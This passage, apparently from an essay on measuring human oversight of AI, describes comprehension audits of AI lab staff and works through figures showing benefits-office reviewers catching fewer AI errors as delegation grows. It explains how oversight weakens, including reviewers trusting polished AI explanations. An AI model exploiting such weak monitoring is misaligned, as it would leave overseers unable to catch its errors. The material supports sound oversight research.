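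Self-reporting is the hardest of these problems, because companies know which answers look good. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. Certificates do not solve this problem. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under an international standard for managing AI, but auditors for that standard check whether processes exist, not whether staff understand the work.

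Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits instead. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. They need to thoroughly understand its design, how the implementation behaves and how they carried out the work, and to know the findings well. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team understands each important part. If the team fails, work on that piece and any release that depends on it stop until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything.

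The dashboard could publish the pass rate, and auditing only a sample of the work keeps the burden low. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, ten random audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it doesn't understand 2%, the chance is only 18%, so the audits would detect a general decline much better than a rare but serious lapse.

A team that knows auditors are coming will also study for the audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite evidence that people check automated output more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. They rightly count this as a benefit, but it also means that audited teams may understand more than unaudited ones, so the pass rate would be a poor estimate for the rest of the industry. Being able to explain a design also doesn't prove that somebody would notice an error planted in it, so the same auditors could run seeded-error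 tests too.

### A worked reading

Suppose twelve benefits offices each publish figures for delegation, coverage and detection for two years. Together they decide 100,000 claims a month. Independent rechecks show that their AI systems get 4% of claims wrong in both years, and that errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed claims. Staff correct every error they notice.

| Monthly figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
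|---|---|---|
| Claims that AI decides (delegation) | 40,000 (40%) | 60,000 (60%) |
| AI decisions that staff review (coverage) | 20,000 (50%) | 30,000 (50%) |
| AI errors | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| AI errors among reviewed claims | 800 | 1,200 |
| Errors that reviewers catch (detection) | 480 (60%) | 360 (30%) |
| Wrong AI decisions that go out | 1,120 | 2,040 |

Someone who saw only delegation would learn that the offices rely more on AI, which might mean faster payments. If they saw only coverage, they would be reassured that staff review 50% more AI decisions than a year ago. If they saw only detection, they would suspect that reviewers had become careless or that this year's seeded errors were harder to spot.

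Together, the figures suggest that reviewers are overloaded. If the offices employ as many reviewers as before, each reviewer has a third less time per review. Coverage stayed at 50% because staff hurried, and the share of AI errors that people stopped fell from 30% to 15%. This is why Chan and colleagues recommend reading metrics in combination. They would be especially concerned if AI use in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI's work rose at the same time.

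Overload is still only the most likely explanation. With 50 seeded claims in each office, or 600 in all, chance would move the detection rate by only about four percentage points either way. But the errors may have become harder to spot, which the offices could check by reusing a hundred from the first year with new names and dates. A software update could also be responsible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs that an AI system's answer was accurate. If the system began attaching a polished explanation to each decision in the second year, reviewers might have trusted it more. The offices could test this by hiding the explanation on half of the seeded claims.

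The figures don't yet show whether claimants are worse off, because people make mistakes too. The number of wrong decisions from AI rises by 82%, but if caseworkers get 3% of their own claims wrong, the total rises by only 11%, from 2,920 to 3,240 a month. After review, 2.8% of AI's decisions were wrong in the first year, slightly below that 3%, and 3.4% were wrong in the second, slightly above it.

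A council would do better to hire more reviewers, or slow the handover of claims until its current reviewers can keep up, than to order staff to review every AI decision. Reviewing every decision with the same staff would double the number of reviews and probably lower detection even further.
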